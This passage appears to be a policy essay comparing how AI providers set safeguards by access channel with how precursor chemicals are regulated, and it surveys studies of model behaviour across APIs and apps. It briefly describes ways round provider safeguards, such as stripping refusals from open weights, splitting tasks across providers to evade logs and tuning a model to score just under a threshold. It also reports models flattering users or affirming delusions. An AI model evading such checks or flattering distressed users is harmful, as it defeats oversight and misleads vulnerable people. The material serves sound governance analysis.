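# Safeguards for AI models by access channel, and what precursor chemical controls teach about them

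## Precursor chemical controls and the four ways to reach an AI model

Companies that develop large AI models often offer the same model by several routes. A member of the public can use an app, a software firm can connect its own product to the model over the internet, and a bank or hospital can negotiate a contract for its staff. Some developers also publish the model itself, so that anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. For each route, the developer has to decide what the model will refuse, how much to find out about the user and what records to keep. It could apply one standard everywhere or fit the safeguards to the route. The choice is hard because the developer has considerable control over the model on some routes and almost none on others.

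Chemical suppliers and their regulators have worked on a similar problem since the late 1980s. A precursor is a chemical that people can turn into an illegal drug or an explosive. Many precursors also have large lawful markets, so governments allow the trade but impose duties that vary with the chemical and the kind of business that handles it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), which concerns firms that build on other companies' models, compares model developers to chemical manufacturers. A chemical manufacturer may never meet the person who uses its product, but it still has a legal duty to help prevent misuse. By the same reasoning, model developers might have to vet customers who want to modify a model significantly.

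### The four access channels

An access channel is the route by which a user reaches a model. The most familiar is the consumer interface, an app or website where a person uses the model directly. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, unveiled its model Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity (Krywko, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, 2026). A provider can turn away new subscribers in this way because its subscribers' conversations run on machines it controls.

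A developer API (application programming interface) is a paid connection through which other people's software sends requests to a model that the provider runs. For example, when a pupil types a question into a firm's homework-help website, the firm's server adds its own instructions and forwards everything to the provider, and the answer returns the same way. The firm is the provider's customer, and the provider does not know who the pupil is, but it controls the key that lets the firm's software connect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI companies' published safety policies, quotes one policy that combines such keys with caps on requests and, for users with high output needs, know-your-customer checks, in which a seller establishes who the buyer is.

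An enterprise contract is a negotiated agreement with an organisation, often with its own terms on data, security and permitted use. A pharmaceutical company might want its chemists to put unpublished research into a model. It could ask the provider to keep no copy of their questions, and to let the model discuss toxic compounds that it would refuse to discuss with a new anonymous account. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends an approach similar to the second request. Providers would apply safeguards to recently created anonymous accounts and could lift them for enterprise customers, while threatening to cut off anyone who attempts misuse.

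Open weights are the trained parameters of a model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, released in a form that anyone can download, run and alter. For example, Moonshot planned to release the full weights of Kimi K3 by 27 July, ten days after its launch, which would let other organisations host and modify the model that subscribers were paying to use. Releasing the weights alone does not make a model open source, because the standard definition also asks for an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that met this requirement. Mozilla estimates that the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so any ability that a closed provider guards carefully may be openly available within half a year.

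With the first three of these channels, the model normally stays on computers that the provider runs or supervises, so the provider can block a request or close an account. It can do neither once someone has downloaded the model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that monitoring is often infeasible for developers of open-weight models, and that whoever holds the weights can remove the built-in safeguards, frequently with very little computing power. The same paper judged that the benefits of open models at the frontier still probably outweighed the added risk, but warned that this could change. Licence terms are a weak substitute for the provider's control. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but they were allegedly used that way anyway, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes as proof that legal protection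 does little in practice once weights are public.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls access control the most consequential layer of protection because it determines whether anyone can enforce the later layers. That work is about models trained on biological data such as genomes. These models cannot assess a user's intent or refuse a request. The argument applies less strongly to chat models, which can refuse requests unless someone has trained them not to.

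Proposals vary safeguards by access channel in two ways. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would use a model's capability to determine which channels it is released through. Deliberately limited models for education could be released as open weights and offered to anonymous users, stronger models would require registration, and models at or near the frontier would go only to vetted organisations. *Superintelligence Strategy* would instead vary the safeguards on a single model, already on sale, according to the customer. A provider could adopt either approach or both.

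### Why states control ingredients as well as drugs

Early drug treaties dealt mainly with the drugs themselves. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors how governments carry out the United Nations drug conventions, says in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that the 1988 convention broke new ground by covering the diversion of precursor chemicals. Diversion is the movement of a lawfully made or supplied product into unlawful hands or use.

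Precursor controls work through the chemical industry because makers of illegal drugs need chemicals to synthesise, extract or purify almost anything they sell, and they usually get them, directly or indirectly, from legitimate companies. These companies are easier to regulate than hidden laboratories because they have addresses, invoices and reputations. The US Drug Enforcement Administration's *Chemical Handler's Manual* (2022) describes how the United States came to this view. Clandestine drug production, above all of methamphetamine, grew enormously during the 1980s. The agency also found that American firms were exporting large quantities of acetone, methyl ethyl ketone and potassium permanganate to cocaine-producing countries, and that significant amounts were ending up in cocaine laboratories. Congress responded in 1988 with a law that covered twenty chemicals and the machines that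 press tablets and fill capsules.

Banning most of these substances was never a serious option. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025) puts lawful use of drug precursors in the EU at 10.6 million tonnes a year, in products that range from fertilisers and dyes to batteries and medicines. Member states reported about 541 tonnes of precursors in seizures, thefts and similar incidents in 2023. Comparing the two figures gives a sense of how many legitimate buyers a blunt rule would affect, but it doesn't give a rate of diversion, because nobody knows how much goes undetected and much of what police seize was never part of the lawful trade.

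The DEA credits the 1988 law with a fall in the number of methamphetamine laboratories seized over its first three years. But the agency is judging its own programme, and the number of seizures depends on police effort as well as on how many laboratories exist. According to the manual, as shipments from the United States to cocaine-producing countries declined, suppliers elsewhere took over the business, and the US government began to press other governments for controls of their own.

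### Article 12 of the 1988 convention

The common framework for those controls is Article 12 of the United Nations drug-trafficking convention (1988). States adopted the convention in December 1988, and it came into force on 11 November 1990, according to the United Nations Treaty Series. By November 2024 it bound 191 states and, for the purposes of Article 12, the European Union. Additions that took effect on 3 December 2024 brought the number of chemicals covered under the convention to 51. These counts come from INCB's yearly report, *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025).

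Article 12 first requires each state to take the measures it thinks appropriate to prevent diversion of the chemicals listed in Table I and Table II. To add a chemical to either table, a government or INCB notifies the UN Secretary-General. INCB then assesses whether illicit drug makers use the substance frequently, and whether the resulting trade does enough damage to public health or society to warrant international action. It must also weigh the substance's lawful uses and how easily both lawful and unlawful users could switch to something else. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of member states, then decides by a two-thirds majority. The listing takes full effect 180 days after the Secretary-General communicates it.

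States' duties differ between domestic and international trade. They must monitor domestic manufacture and distribution, but the methods are optional. They may license businesses and premises, require permits, or stop firms from stockpiling more than normal trade requires. The article is stricter on international trade, where states must run a monitoring system that helps to identify suspicious transactions, provide for seizure when there is sufficient evidence of an illicit purpose, and require proper labels and documents, with the documents kept for at least two years. This division explains why the American and European systems share a basic structure but differ in much else.

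The article also requires manufacturers, importers, exporters, wholesalers and retailers to tell the authorities about suspicious orders. A precursor typically passes from a bulk manufacturer to a distributor, which stores it and resells it in smaller lots, then perhaps to a retailer, and finally to the user, with carriers and warehouses in between. Each business knows its own customers but seldom knows who they sell to. The convention puts the duty on every link so that it doesn't rely on any single firm to see the whole chain.

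The AI channels correspond fairly well to this chain. A consumer interface resembles a manufacturer selling through its own shop, and an enterprise contract resembles a bulk sale to a factory for its own use. The developer API resembles a sale through a distributor, since the homework website's operator knows, or could find out, who its pupils are, while the model provider knows only the operator.

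### The American lists and the European categories

The United States divides its controlled chemicals into List I and List II. Chemicals on both lists have lawful uses but are also used to make illegal drugs. The legal definition distinguishes List I chemicals by their importance to the manufacture of a controlled drug. In *Chemical Registration Investigations*, a DEA presentation for industry, Howery says that List I chemicals become part of the finished drug, while List II chemicals are usually solvents and reagents that also go into everyday products.

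Businesses that make, import, export or distribute List I chemicals must, with some exceptions, register with the DEA every year. The agency considers an applicant's protections against diversion, compliance with the law, relevant convictions and experience in the trade. Investigators inspect the site before approval and inspect newly approved firms again within a year. Firms that handle only List II chemicals don't have to register. Both groups must keep records of regulated transactions and report suspicious orders, meaning those with an extraordinary quantity, an uncommon method of payment or delivery, or any other circumstance that points to illegal use. The American system therefore bases entry requirements on how critical the chemical is, but gives all these firms much the same basic duty to watch transactions. This partly answers whether to set one standard or several, since a regulator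 can tier one safeguard and keep another uniform.

The 1988 law required only records and reports, not registration. It also exempted over-the-counter medicines, so traffickers began extracting ephedrine from capsules and tablets. In 1993, Congress closed that gap and began requiring registration. Limits on retail sales came later.

The European Union sorts drug precursors into four categories. Category 1 holds the most critical substances, which supply the core molecule of a drug. It includes some designer precursors, which chemists create to avoid the lists and have no known lawful use outside research. Category 2 covers less sensitive chemicals, and category 3 covers bulk chemicals with widespread lawful uses. Category 4 covers medicines that contain ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, and applies only to trade with countries outside the EU.

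Duties depend on the chemical's category. In the strictest category, a company needs a licence, must secure its premises and appoint a responsible officer, and may sell only to customers who hold a licence or registration. A company that trades category 3 chemicals only within the EU doesn't have to register. About 4,000 licences and registrations were active in 2023, and the Commission estimates that small and medium-sized firms held some 92% of them. Two regulations currently set these rules, one for the internal market and one for external trade. In December 2025 the Commission proposed replacing both with a single regulation.

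### Pre-export notices

Under Article 12, a government can ask to be notified before any Table I chemical is exported to its territory. The exporting country's authorities must then send the names and addresses of the exporter and importer, the substance and quantity, the expected point of entry and the expected date of dispatch. The importing country can check whether the buyer exists and plausibly needs that much, and can object before the goods leave. By November 2024, 122 governments had formally requested these notices, many of them for Table II chemicals as well.

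Since 2006 countries have sent these notices through an INCB system called PEN Online. More than 190 countries and territories used it in 2025 to monitor over 34,000 planned shipments, according to Mishra's *UN drug alert stops shipment that could have made 1.6 billion lethal fentanyl doses*. In March of that year the system led to the interception of three tons of a fentanyl precursor, enough to make an estimated 1.4 to 3.3 tons of the drug. The substance had come under the convention only in December 2024, as the UN Information Service noted in *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people across the globe* (2026). Before then, the treaty would not have required anyone to announce the shipment.

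Such catches are rare. In the year to November 2024, importing governments objected to 8% of the notices, mostly for administrative reasons, and most of those shipments later went ahead. The system also depends on authorities reading the notices. INCB's presentation *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025) reports that they have viewed 85% of the notices since the launch.

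### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Three tons of a precursor yield a limited amount of fentanyl, and then the drug-maker has to buy more, which gives a supplier or customs officer another chance to notice. A model's output is information, so someone who obtains dangerous instructions can reuse them, send them to a friend or post them without returning to the model. A safeguard that catches misuse at the third or fourth attempt may therefore catch it too late. This difference is smaller when the misuse needs the model's continued work, as in a fraud that runs for weeks with an AI system writing every message, because the user has to keep coming back.

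Precursor rules also rely heavily on weight and volume. The DEA sets threshold quantities for many chemicals and does not regulate sales below them, and an order far beyond a customer's normal needs is the classic warning sign. AI providers can count requests and words, but these counts are a poor measure of danger, because a harmful answer may fit on one page and a harmless customer may generate millions of pages a month.

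Precursor controls also depend on physical shipment. A drum of chemicals needs a truck, a label and a dispatch date, and a pre-export notice works because days or weeks pass between the order and the border. Downloading a model's weights involves no such delay. The weights can also be copied, so seizing one copy leaves the others working, whereas a thief whose stolen drum is seized no longer has the chemicals.

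For models that stay on the provider's machines, though, the comparison understates the provider's control. A chemical distributor loses sight of its product at delivery, whereas an AI provider keeps the model and can inspect each request as it arrives, unless it has promised not to. If a distributor learns after delivery that a customer was a front company, it can report the sale and hope that the police find the chemicals. An API provider can cancel such a customer's key within minutes, but a developer that has published its model's weights can't cut off access this way.

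## Deciding which capabilities need control

An AI provider that can block requests and close accounts still has to decide which of a model's abilities justify doing so. Few people would want identity checks for help with a cover letter, but many would want them for help breaking into a hospital's network. Chemical regulators make a similar choice when they list the substances to control. Since about 2010, traffickers have repeatedly got around these lists by switching to chemicals that aren't on them.

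### Two tests for a chemical

The EU's four categories are based on how essential a chemical is to making a drug and how much lawful trade it has. These two criteria can conflict. BMK, a key precursor of amphetamine, has a lawful use as a fragrance and flavouring agent, but it has been in category 1, the strictest, since the 1990s because it contains the core of the drug molecule. The scale of lawful trade matters more for the bulk chemicals in category 3.

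Regulators also consider whether a chemical has caused problems before. Firms that trade acetic anhydride or red phosphorus inside the EU must register because both have caused particular trouble. The European Commission considered cutting its list back to the chemicals in the UN convention, which would have removed controls on eleven substances. It dropped the idea partly because of red phosphorus, which matters little worldwide but which methamphetamine producers in Czechia had used heavily.

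A provider could apply the same two tests to a model's abilities. It would first ask how much the model adds to a harmful project, since a restriction achieves little if a textbook or an older model would do as well. It would then ask how many people want the same ability for lawful reasons. The ability to find software flaws scores high on both tests, because intruders and the companies that repair the flaws both need to find them. Regulators require a license for chemicals that score high on both, such as BMK, instead of banning them.

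### How designer precursors defeated the lists

Most designer precursors are simple modifications of a listed chemical, which a drug maker can easily convert back into the original. The European Commission's impact assessment gives yearly EU seizures of key precursors, meaning category 1 chemicals and their designer substitutes:

| Year | Traditional precursors (tonnes) | Designer precursors (tonnes) | Designer share |
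|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 4.6 | 18.4 | 80% |
| 2013 | 37.3 | 53.4 | 59% |
| 2014 | 3.4 | 11.7 | 77% |
| 2015 | 8.9 | 7.2 | 45% |
| 2016 | 6.6 | 15.6 | 70% |
| 2017 | 13.9 | 35.6 | 72% |
| 2018 | 10.7 | 70.3 | 87% |
| 2019 | 14.0 | 38.9 | 74% |
| 2020 | 6.5 | 36.1 | 85% |
| 2021 | 7.3 | 16.6 | 70% |
| 2022 | 6.8 | 40.8 | 86% |
| 2023 | 14.2 | 131.1 | 90% |

Designer precursors made up most of the total in every year except 2015, and the amount seized more than tripled between 2022 and 2023. (The assessment's text gives a 2023 total of 142.5 tonnes, slightly below the sum of its own yearly figures, but the designer share is about 90% either way.) Seizures of traditional precursors were also higher in 2023 than in 2012. The figures vary widely from year to year, partly reflect police effort, and cover only part of the supply. Police and customs seized about 48 tonnes in 2022, but making the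 amphetamines and ecstasy that Europeans consumed that year would have taken 197.5 to 378.5 tonnes.

Once BMK was controlled, traffickers switched to a substitute called APAAN. The EU listed APAAN in late 2013, and seizures of it fell sharply. By 2018 a new substitute, APAA, had emerged, and traffickers who expected the EU to list it soon began switching to another, MAPA. The EU listed both in 2020, and seizures of both declined. It then had to list two more substitutes, EAPA in 2022 and DEPAPD in 2023.

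Each listing did affect the chemical it named. Before the EU listed two precursors of the drug MDMA in late 2020, seizures of them totalled about 8,000 kg a year, and by 2023 they had fallen to 51 kg. Listing a chemical quickly also helped. Police first seized EAPA in 2020, the EU listed it two years later, and by 2023 seizures had stopped. But in 2023 total seizures of designer precursors reached their highest level in the series, so a regulator who judged the system by these cases alone would have wrongly thought it was working well.

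The EU was slow partly because its procedure for adding a chemical can easily take a year. The Commission must consult the public, notify trading partners and give the Council and Parliament two months to object. Traffickers can design a replacement in less time. Officials also struggle to recognise new substances, which often have no standard name or registry number. Police carry scanners that compare samples with a library of known chemicals, which may not include new ones.

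EU law has a catch-all clause that lets governments act against suspicious trade in unlisted chemicals, but it doesn't require them to, and only a few have adopted the national rules needed to use it. Authorities that have these powers find it hard to gather enough evidence when a substance is unlisted. For trade with countries outside the EU, the clause lets authorities stop a shipment but doesn't provide for seizing it.

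### Listing whole families in advance

Regulators have responded by listing close relatives of a controlled chemical before anyone is known to have used them. In March 2024 all the members of the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted to add fifteen relatives of two known precursors to the convention's tables. Most of the fifteen had never been found, so they didn't meet the convention's requirement for evidence of use in illicit manufacture. The EU had already listed the same substances that January.

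National rules vary in how broadly they define a family of chemicals. The European Commission reports that China controls a whole class of relatives of two precursors without limit, while Canada's rules extend to derivatives and analogues in general. Mexico worked with its chemical industry to name each relative of one precursor, aiming to leave no loopholes.

A broad definition saves regulators from predicting the next substitute, but it makes the law harder to apply. Experts from EU bodies, Belgium and the Netherlands compared a list of about 100 potential designer precursors with a general chemical formula meant to cover the same substances. The formula captured 173 substances, including 73 that were not on the list, but omitted six that were on it. Companies need one or two hours to check whether they stock a newly listed substance if it has a registry number, and seven to twelve if the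 law describes a family or a formula. Of 27 national authorities surveyed, 6 wanted to extend advance listing as far as possible, while 13 wanted a limited extension or none.

The main argument for accepting these drawbacks is that designer precursors have almost no lawful market. Declared lawful use in the EU averaged around 70 kg a year between 2018 and 2022, or 0.002% of the total for category 1. A ban that covers too many of these chemicals therefore affects few buyers, mostly researchers who need tiny amounts.

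The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would create a separate category for designer precursors and allow new ways of listing them. The Commission's preferred version covers only chemically viable, easy-to-use derivatives of precursors that police have already seized. Businesses could still use banned substances for lawful purposes, mainly research, if they notified the authorities or obtained a licence. The proposal would also simplify the rules for ordinary trade, which should save €25.27 million a year in administrative costs, according to the European Parliament's *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors*.

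It is hard to know how well this would work. The Commission assumes that the ban, together with a stronger catch-all clause, could cut the availability of precursors for illegal drug-making by around 60% for at least two years. But it also says that a quantitative projection isn't possible, and the board that reviews EU impact assessments asked it to substantiate the figure. The closest precedent is for finished drugs. The United States controlled fentanyl-related substances as a class in 2018, and its Department of Justice testified that new variants then appeared much more slowly. Traffickers may adapt to family listing too, while lawful businesses would keep paying for the checks.

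The proposal is not yet law. Two European Parliament committees backed it by 85 votes to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026). They also want to let individual countries temporarily restrict an emerging substance that poses a serious or imminent threat. The Commission would decide within three months whether EU-wide measures are needed. Negotiations on the final text can start once the Council, which represents the member governments, agrees on its position.

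The EU still lists chemicals by name. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/314 of 9 February 2026* (2026) added nine precursors to category 1 from 18 September 2026. Eight are used to make synthetic cathinones, a group of stimulants, and one to make amphetamine. The decision followed the first precursor assessments by the EU's drugs agency, EUDA (2026), which notes that authorities dismantled 53 cathinone production sites in the EU in 2023.

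These nine chemicals are poor candidates for an outright ban because laboratories use all of them as reference samples, and the European Commission found actual or possible medical uses for four, including the production of an antidepressant and a muscle relaxant. The Commission chose licensing instead and gave companies four months to prepare. Controls began more than seventeen months after national experts discussed the plan in April 2025.

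### How AI providers set thresholds

AI companies also single out particular models for stricter treatment. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page in its developer documentation, classifies GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Either rating brings extra automated safeguards in the API, which look for suspicious activity and can lead to a temporary loss of access. Customers must also specify the internet addresses their requests will come from before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

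OpenAI assigns one danger rating to a model, but it already varies the safeguards to some extent by access channel. For example, the safeguards in the API differ from those in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

Anthropic keeps a list of Covered Models, defined in its *Covered Models* as models whose capabilities are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create elevated risk if misused. The document gives software engineering, scientific reasoning and cybersecurity as examples of such capabilities. The definition sets no qualifying test score, so an outsider can't use it to predict whether a given model will be designated.

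By November 2026 the list had six entries. Anthropic designated Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, their 5.1 versions on 31 August and their 5.2 versions on 9 November. Designation sets common conditions, including a minimum period for keeping records of use, that apply in Anthropic's own apps, in its API and on other companies' cloud platforms. It doesn't determine who gets access, since only approved partners can use the Mythos models, while the Fable models are generally available.

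The two companies are ahead of traditional chemical control in acting on what a model can do, without waiting for evidence that criminals are using it. The UN first listed precursors on that basis in 2024. But the companies also rate their own products, whereas chemical manufacturers don't decide whether theirs go on the EU's list. For the nine new precursors, a member state asked for an assessment, EUDA carried it out and the Commission made the decision. An AI company that applies controls at a low level of capability may lose customers to a less cautious rival, which gives it a reason to set the threshold higher.

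Another weakness of Anthropic's definition is that it compares a model with earlier generations. A new model that is only slightly better than a Covered Model would not be a substantial step up, so it could fall outside the definition despite being just as dangerous. Anthropic has avoided this so far by also designating the 5.1 and 5.2 versions. With a fixed standard of danger, coverage would depend less on the company's discretion.

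### Substitutes for a listed model

Customers can switch from a listed model to an unlisted one, much as traffickers switched from APAA to MAPA. Anthropic's earlier models stay outside the policy, so a customer who dislikes the new conditions can use an earlier model. Another provider may sell a model of similar ability that it has rated differently or not rated, and some models are free to download.

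How much substitution matters depends on what the user gives up. A trafficker who switches to a designer precursor has to add a step but still ends up with the same drug. Someone who switches to an older AI model gets weaker help, and no extra step turns it into the newer one. If the provider has set the threshold correctly, the older model lacks the ability that made the newer one dangerous. A rival's model of equal strength is much more like a designer precursor, and in one way a better substitute, because the user doesn't have to convert anything.

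Some users could also get around a threshold without finding an equally capable model. They might give an unlisted model better tools, let it make many more attempts, or divide a task among several models so that none does all of it. A provider that tests each model alone, with few tools and little time, could rate it as safer than it is in practice.

AI providers have a timing advantage over precursor regulators. Traffickers develop designer precursors in secret, and regulators often learn of them from a seizure, whereas an AI company can test and rate its new model before launch. That advantage would shrink if the rating had to go through a procedure like the EU's. Anthropic designated three pairs of models in five months, while more than three times as long passed between the experts' meeting on the nine precursors and the start of controls.

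### What a family-wide rule would mean for models

One way to define a family of models is by descent. Any model derived from a listed one would start with the same status, including later versions, smaller versions and versions that a customer has trained further. This rule would be fairly easy to apply to models that stay on the provider's machines, because the provider knows where they came from. It would be harder to apply to a model that another company trained on the listed model's answers, because its origin might be difficult to prove.

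A rule based only on descent would miss a rival's independently built model. To cover such models, the rule would have to define the family by ability and include any model that reaches a set level on agreed tests, whoever made it. This would be similar to listing chemicals by formula but less exact, because a model's score can change with the instructions, tools and time that testers give it. A developer could also train a model to score just below the set level.

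Both versions would burden lawful users more than the chemical rule does. Designer precursors have a lawful market of a few dozen kilograms a year, but relatives of a powerful model may serve millions of people. If a hospital adapted a listed model to do nothing but schedule appointments, a strict rule of descent would still treat it like the original. The EU's exemptions for research suggest a compromise in which a derived model starts with its parent's status and loses it once tests show that the dangerous ability is gone or out of users' reach. Paying for the tests would be hardest for small firms.

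A company can adopt a rule of descent for its own models but can't impose it on competitors. A rule based on ability would need a regulator or an agreement between companies, and people could get around it through countries that didn't take part. The EU had this problem with two other BMK substitutes it listed in 2020. Both remained widely available because they weren't yet listed internationally.

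## What a provider can see and stop in each channel

Once a provider decides to control an ability, its options for enforcing that decision depend on where the model runs and whether another business stands between the provider and the user.

| | Consumer interface | Developer API | Enterprise contract | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | The provider | The provider, or a cloud company that hosts the model | The provider, or a cloud company that hosts the model | Anyone who downloads them |
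| Does the provider know the end user? | It knows the account, but not always the person | It knows the developer, and the end user only if the developer passes on a code | It knows the organisation, and individual staff only if the contract provides for it | No |
| What can it log? | Whole conversations | Requests and answers, but not the rest of the developer's product | Whatever the contract allows | Nothing on other people's machines |
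| Can it refuse a single request? | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the agreed rules | No, and users can remove the refusals it trained into the model |
| Can it withdraw access later? | Yes, by closing the account | Yes, by cancelling the key or blocking one end user | Yes, within the contract's terms | No |

What a provider can see and stop depends largely on who holds the weights, because the provider can log or refuse only requests that pass through its own machines or those of a cloud company that works with it.

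Even in its own app, a provider may know little about the end user. An account has an email address and perhaps a payment card, but neither proves who is typing. ChatGPT also answers people who haven't logged in, which is how Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) tested it for *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*. Through an API, the provider may not even know who originated a request. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that model, that it can be hard to tell whether a developer is seeking harmful biological information or one of the developer's users is doing so without the developer's knowledge.

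A provider can record a whole conversation in its own app, but when it serves a model through an API, it can't see what the developer's software does with the answer. A program could send half of a task to one provider and half to another, leaving each with a log of harmless-looking requests. Some business customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers. OpenAI still screens these customers' traffic for biological and chemical dangers as it passes, so a provider can sometimes block an answer it has promised not to store.

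When a model runs on the provider's machines, its training may lead it to refuse a request, or a separate system may block its answer. For GPT-5's reasoning models, OpenAI runs a fast classifier that picks out anything about biology and passes it to a slower model, which decides whether the user may see the answer. In a deliberately difficult test, the slower model caught 84% of the dangerous material, but about a third of what it flagged was safe. In the API, the company can also hold back answers to a flagged user until this check finishes, or cut an answer off midway. A downloaded model has only its trained refusals, unless the person running it adds a classifier.

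A provider can easily withdraw a person's access to an app, although that person may come back under another name. In the API, cancelling a developer's key cuts off all of the developer's customers, including innocent ones, so OpenAI prefers to block a single end user when the developer has provided a way to identify them. An enterprise contract may require the provider to give notice before ending the service, and a sudden cut-off could harm a hospital that relies on the model.

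### Refusals and warnings

The table shows what a provider could do. Several research teams have tested whether models actually behave differently through an API than in the provider's own app. None of these comparisons covers enterprise contracts or weights that users run themselves.

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, submitted 100 sensitive statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and to ChatGPT running GPT-5, through both the API and the web page. The statements were divided equally among religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and a mixed group that included violence and drugs. The team collected all 400 answers within one week in October 2025. Judges then compared each model's API and web answers to the same statement and decided whether one was more moderated, meaning that it held back more or added more warnings. Two of the researchers judged the pairs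 together, and two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged them separately.

| Judge | Gemini: web page more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: web page more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

In the remaining pairs, the judge thought that both answers were equally moderated or that neither was.

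All the judges tended to rate the web page as stricter, but they disagreed widely about how often it was. Their agreement on moderation, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.04 to 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For ChatGPT, Claude gave the same verdict as the humans in only 14% of pairs. The humans saw no difference between the channels in 90% of the Gemini pairs and 96% of the ChatGPT pairs. In a sample of 100, chance could explain GPT-4o's splits of 18 to 9 and 18 to 13.

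The team also used a classifier that rated each answer separately. It labelled 86% of ChatGPT's web answers as moderated, against 26% of its API answers. For Gemini, the API figure was higher, at 89% against 78% on the web. The study is therefore weak evidence that web pages are stricter, but better evidence that the channels differ, because the lengths of the answers differed far more than chance would explain. Gemini's API answers were 34% longer than its web answers, while ChatGPT's web answers were about twice as long as its API answers. The researchers didn't include harmless questions, so they can't say whether these differences are specific to sensitive topics.

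### Users in distress

Safeguards also include what a model does for a user who may be in danger. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not the Same Protector* with one story of about 120 words. The speaker has fought with someone over a borrowed possession and been hurt, but doesn't say how badly. In July 2026 the researchers gave the story to Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models through an audio API, a voice app and a text app, and collected 30 answers from each combination of model and channel.

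Each of the four models gave 30 answers through the API, and none included a question about whether the user was safe or hurt. In the text apps, that question appeared in 28 of 30 answers from Gemini, 23 from Claude, 4 from GPT and none from Grok. In the voice apps, it appeared in 22 from Claude, 15 from GPT, 8 from Gemini and 4 from Grok. But every API and text-app answer included an instruction to get medical care, whereas in the voice apps only 25 answers each from Claude and Gemini, 21 from GPT and 10 from Grok did.

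The comparison has a serious weakness, because the channels mostly ran different models. For example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered through the API and Gemini 3.5 Flash in the app, and the GPT and Grok versions differed too. Differences between the models could explain some or all of the gap. Claude comes closest to a fair comparison, because Claude Sonnet 5 answered in all three channels. It still went from 0 in the API to more than 20 in the apps. But the input differed, because Claude's API didn't accept audio and was sent a transcript with measurements of the speaker's voice instead. The comparison also used only one story, so it can't show how the models would respond to other emergencies.

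A longer test gave less consistent results. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another AI model played a user drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, each in ChatGPT and through the API, on the same 14 opening scenarios. Research assistants scored every reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating the delusion as true, and for protective behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

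GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, and it referred users to outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller, and ChatGPT did slightly worse than the API. The human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.52 on the overall measures, but the main results held whichever grader the team used.

OpenAI presented the two API versions in its documentation as a way to evaluate the models people used in ChatGPT, so researchers had good reason to expect similar behaviour. However, Kirgis and colleagues reached the API through an intermediary, OpenRouter, which might have affected the results. They also found that timing could matter more than the channel. An earlier benchmark had tested GPT-5 through the API in August 2025 and recorded about ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour. When Kirgis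 and colleagues tested the same API version on the same scenarios in October, the ratio had roughly reversed.

### Accuracy, bias and flattery

The largest comparison is a Stanford University study, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine sets of questions between March and May 2026. They asked each question five times in each channel, opened a new chat every time and sent the matching requests within seconds of each other. They turned off memory and, where possible, web search.

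On average, the API was 3.4 percentage points more accurate than the app. Repeated attempts at the same question also agreed more often, 96.9% of the time in the API and 94.8% in the app. These gaps are modest, but GPT 5.4 Thinking was 4.6 points less accurate in the app than in the API, which is about as much as the average gain from GPT 5.3 to GPT 5.4 in the API.

Some of the larger gaps involved behaviour that matters for safety. A test of flattery gave a model two versions of a personal dispute with the moral roles reversed, and the model failed if it sided with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API than in the app, and the fast version of Gemini 3 Flash scored 19 points better. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant through the API, with 92.8% against 91.5%, but did worse in the app, with 90.8% against 93.9%. An employer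 that used API scores to choose between them could therefore give its staff the model that performs worse in the app.

Encarnación and colleagues found that turning on web search could reverse which channel gave more accurate answers. They put 401 questions from two safety and bias benchmarks to GPT-5.3 Instant in ChatGPT and through the API, with search on and off, and repeated each question three times. Without search, the model was between two and three percentage points more accurate through the API on both benchmarks. Turning search on reversed this on one benchmark, where the model scored 80.6% through the API and 84.4% in ChatGPT.

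Models often vary their answers to the same question, but the team found that this alone couldn't explain the differences. An API answer and a ChatGPT answer disagreed 1.14 to 1.30 times as often as two answers from the less consistent channel. The model refused to answer only six times in 4,812 responses. Those refusals came from four questions, only one of which produced a refusal in both channels.

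### Intended and accidental differences

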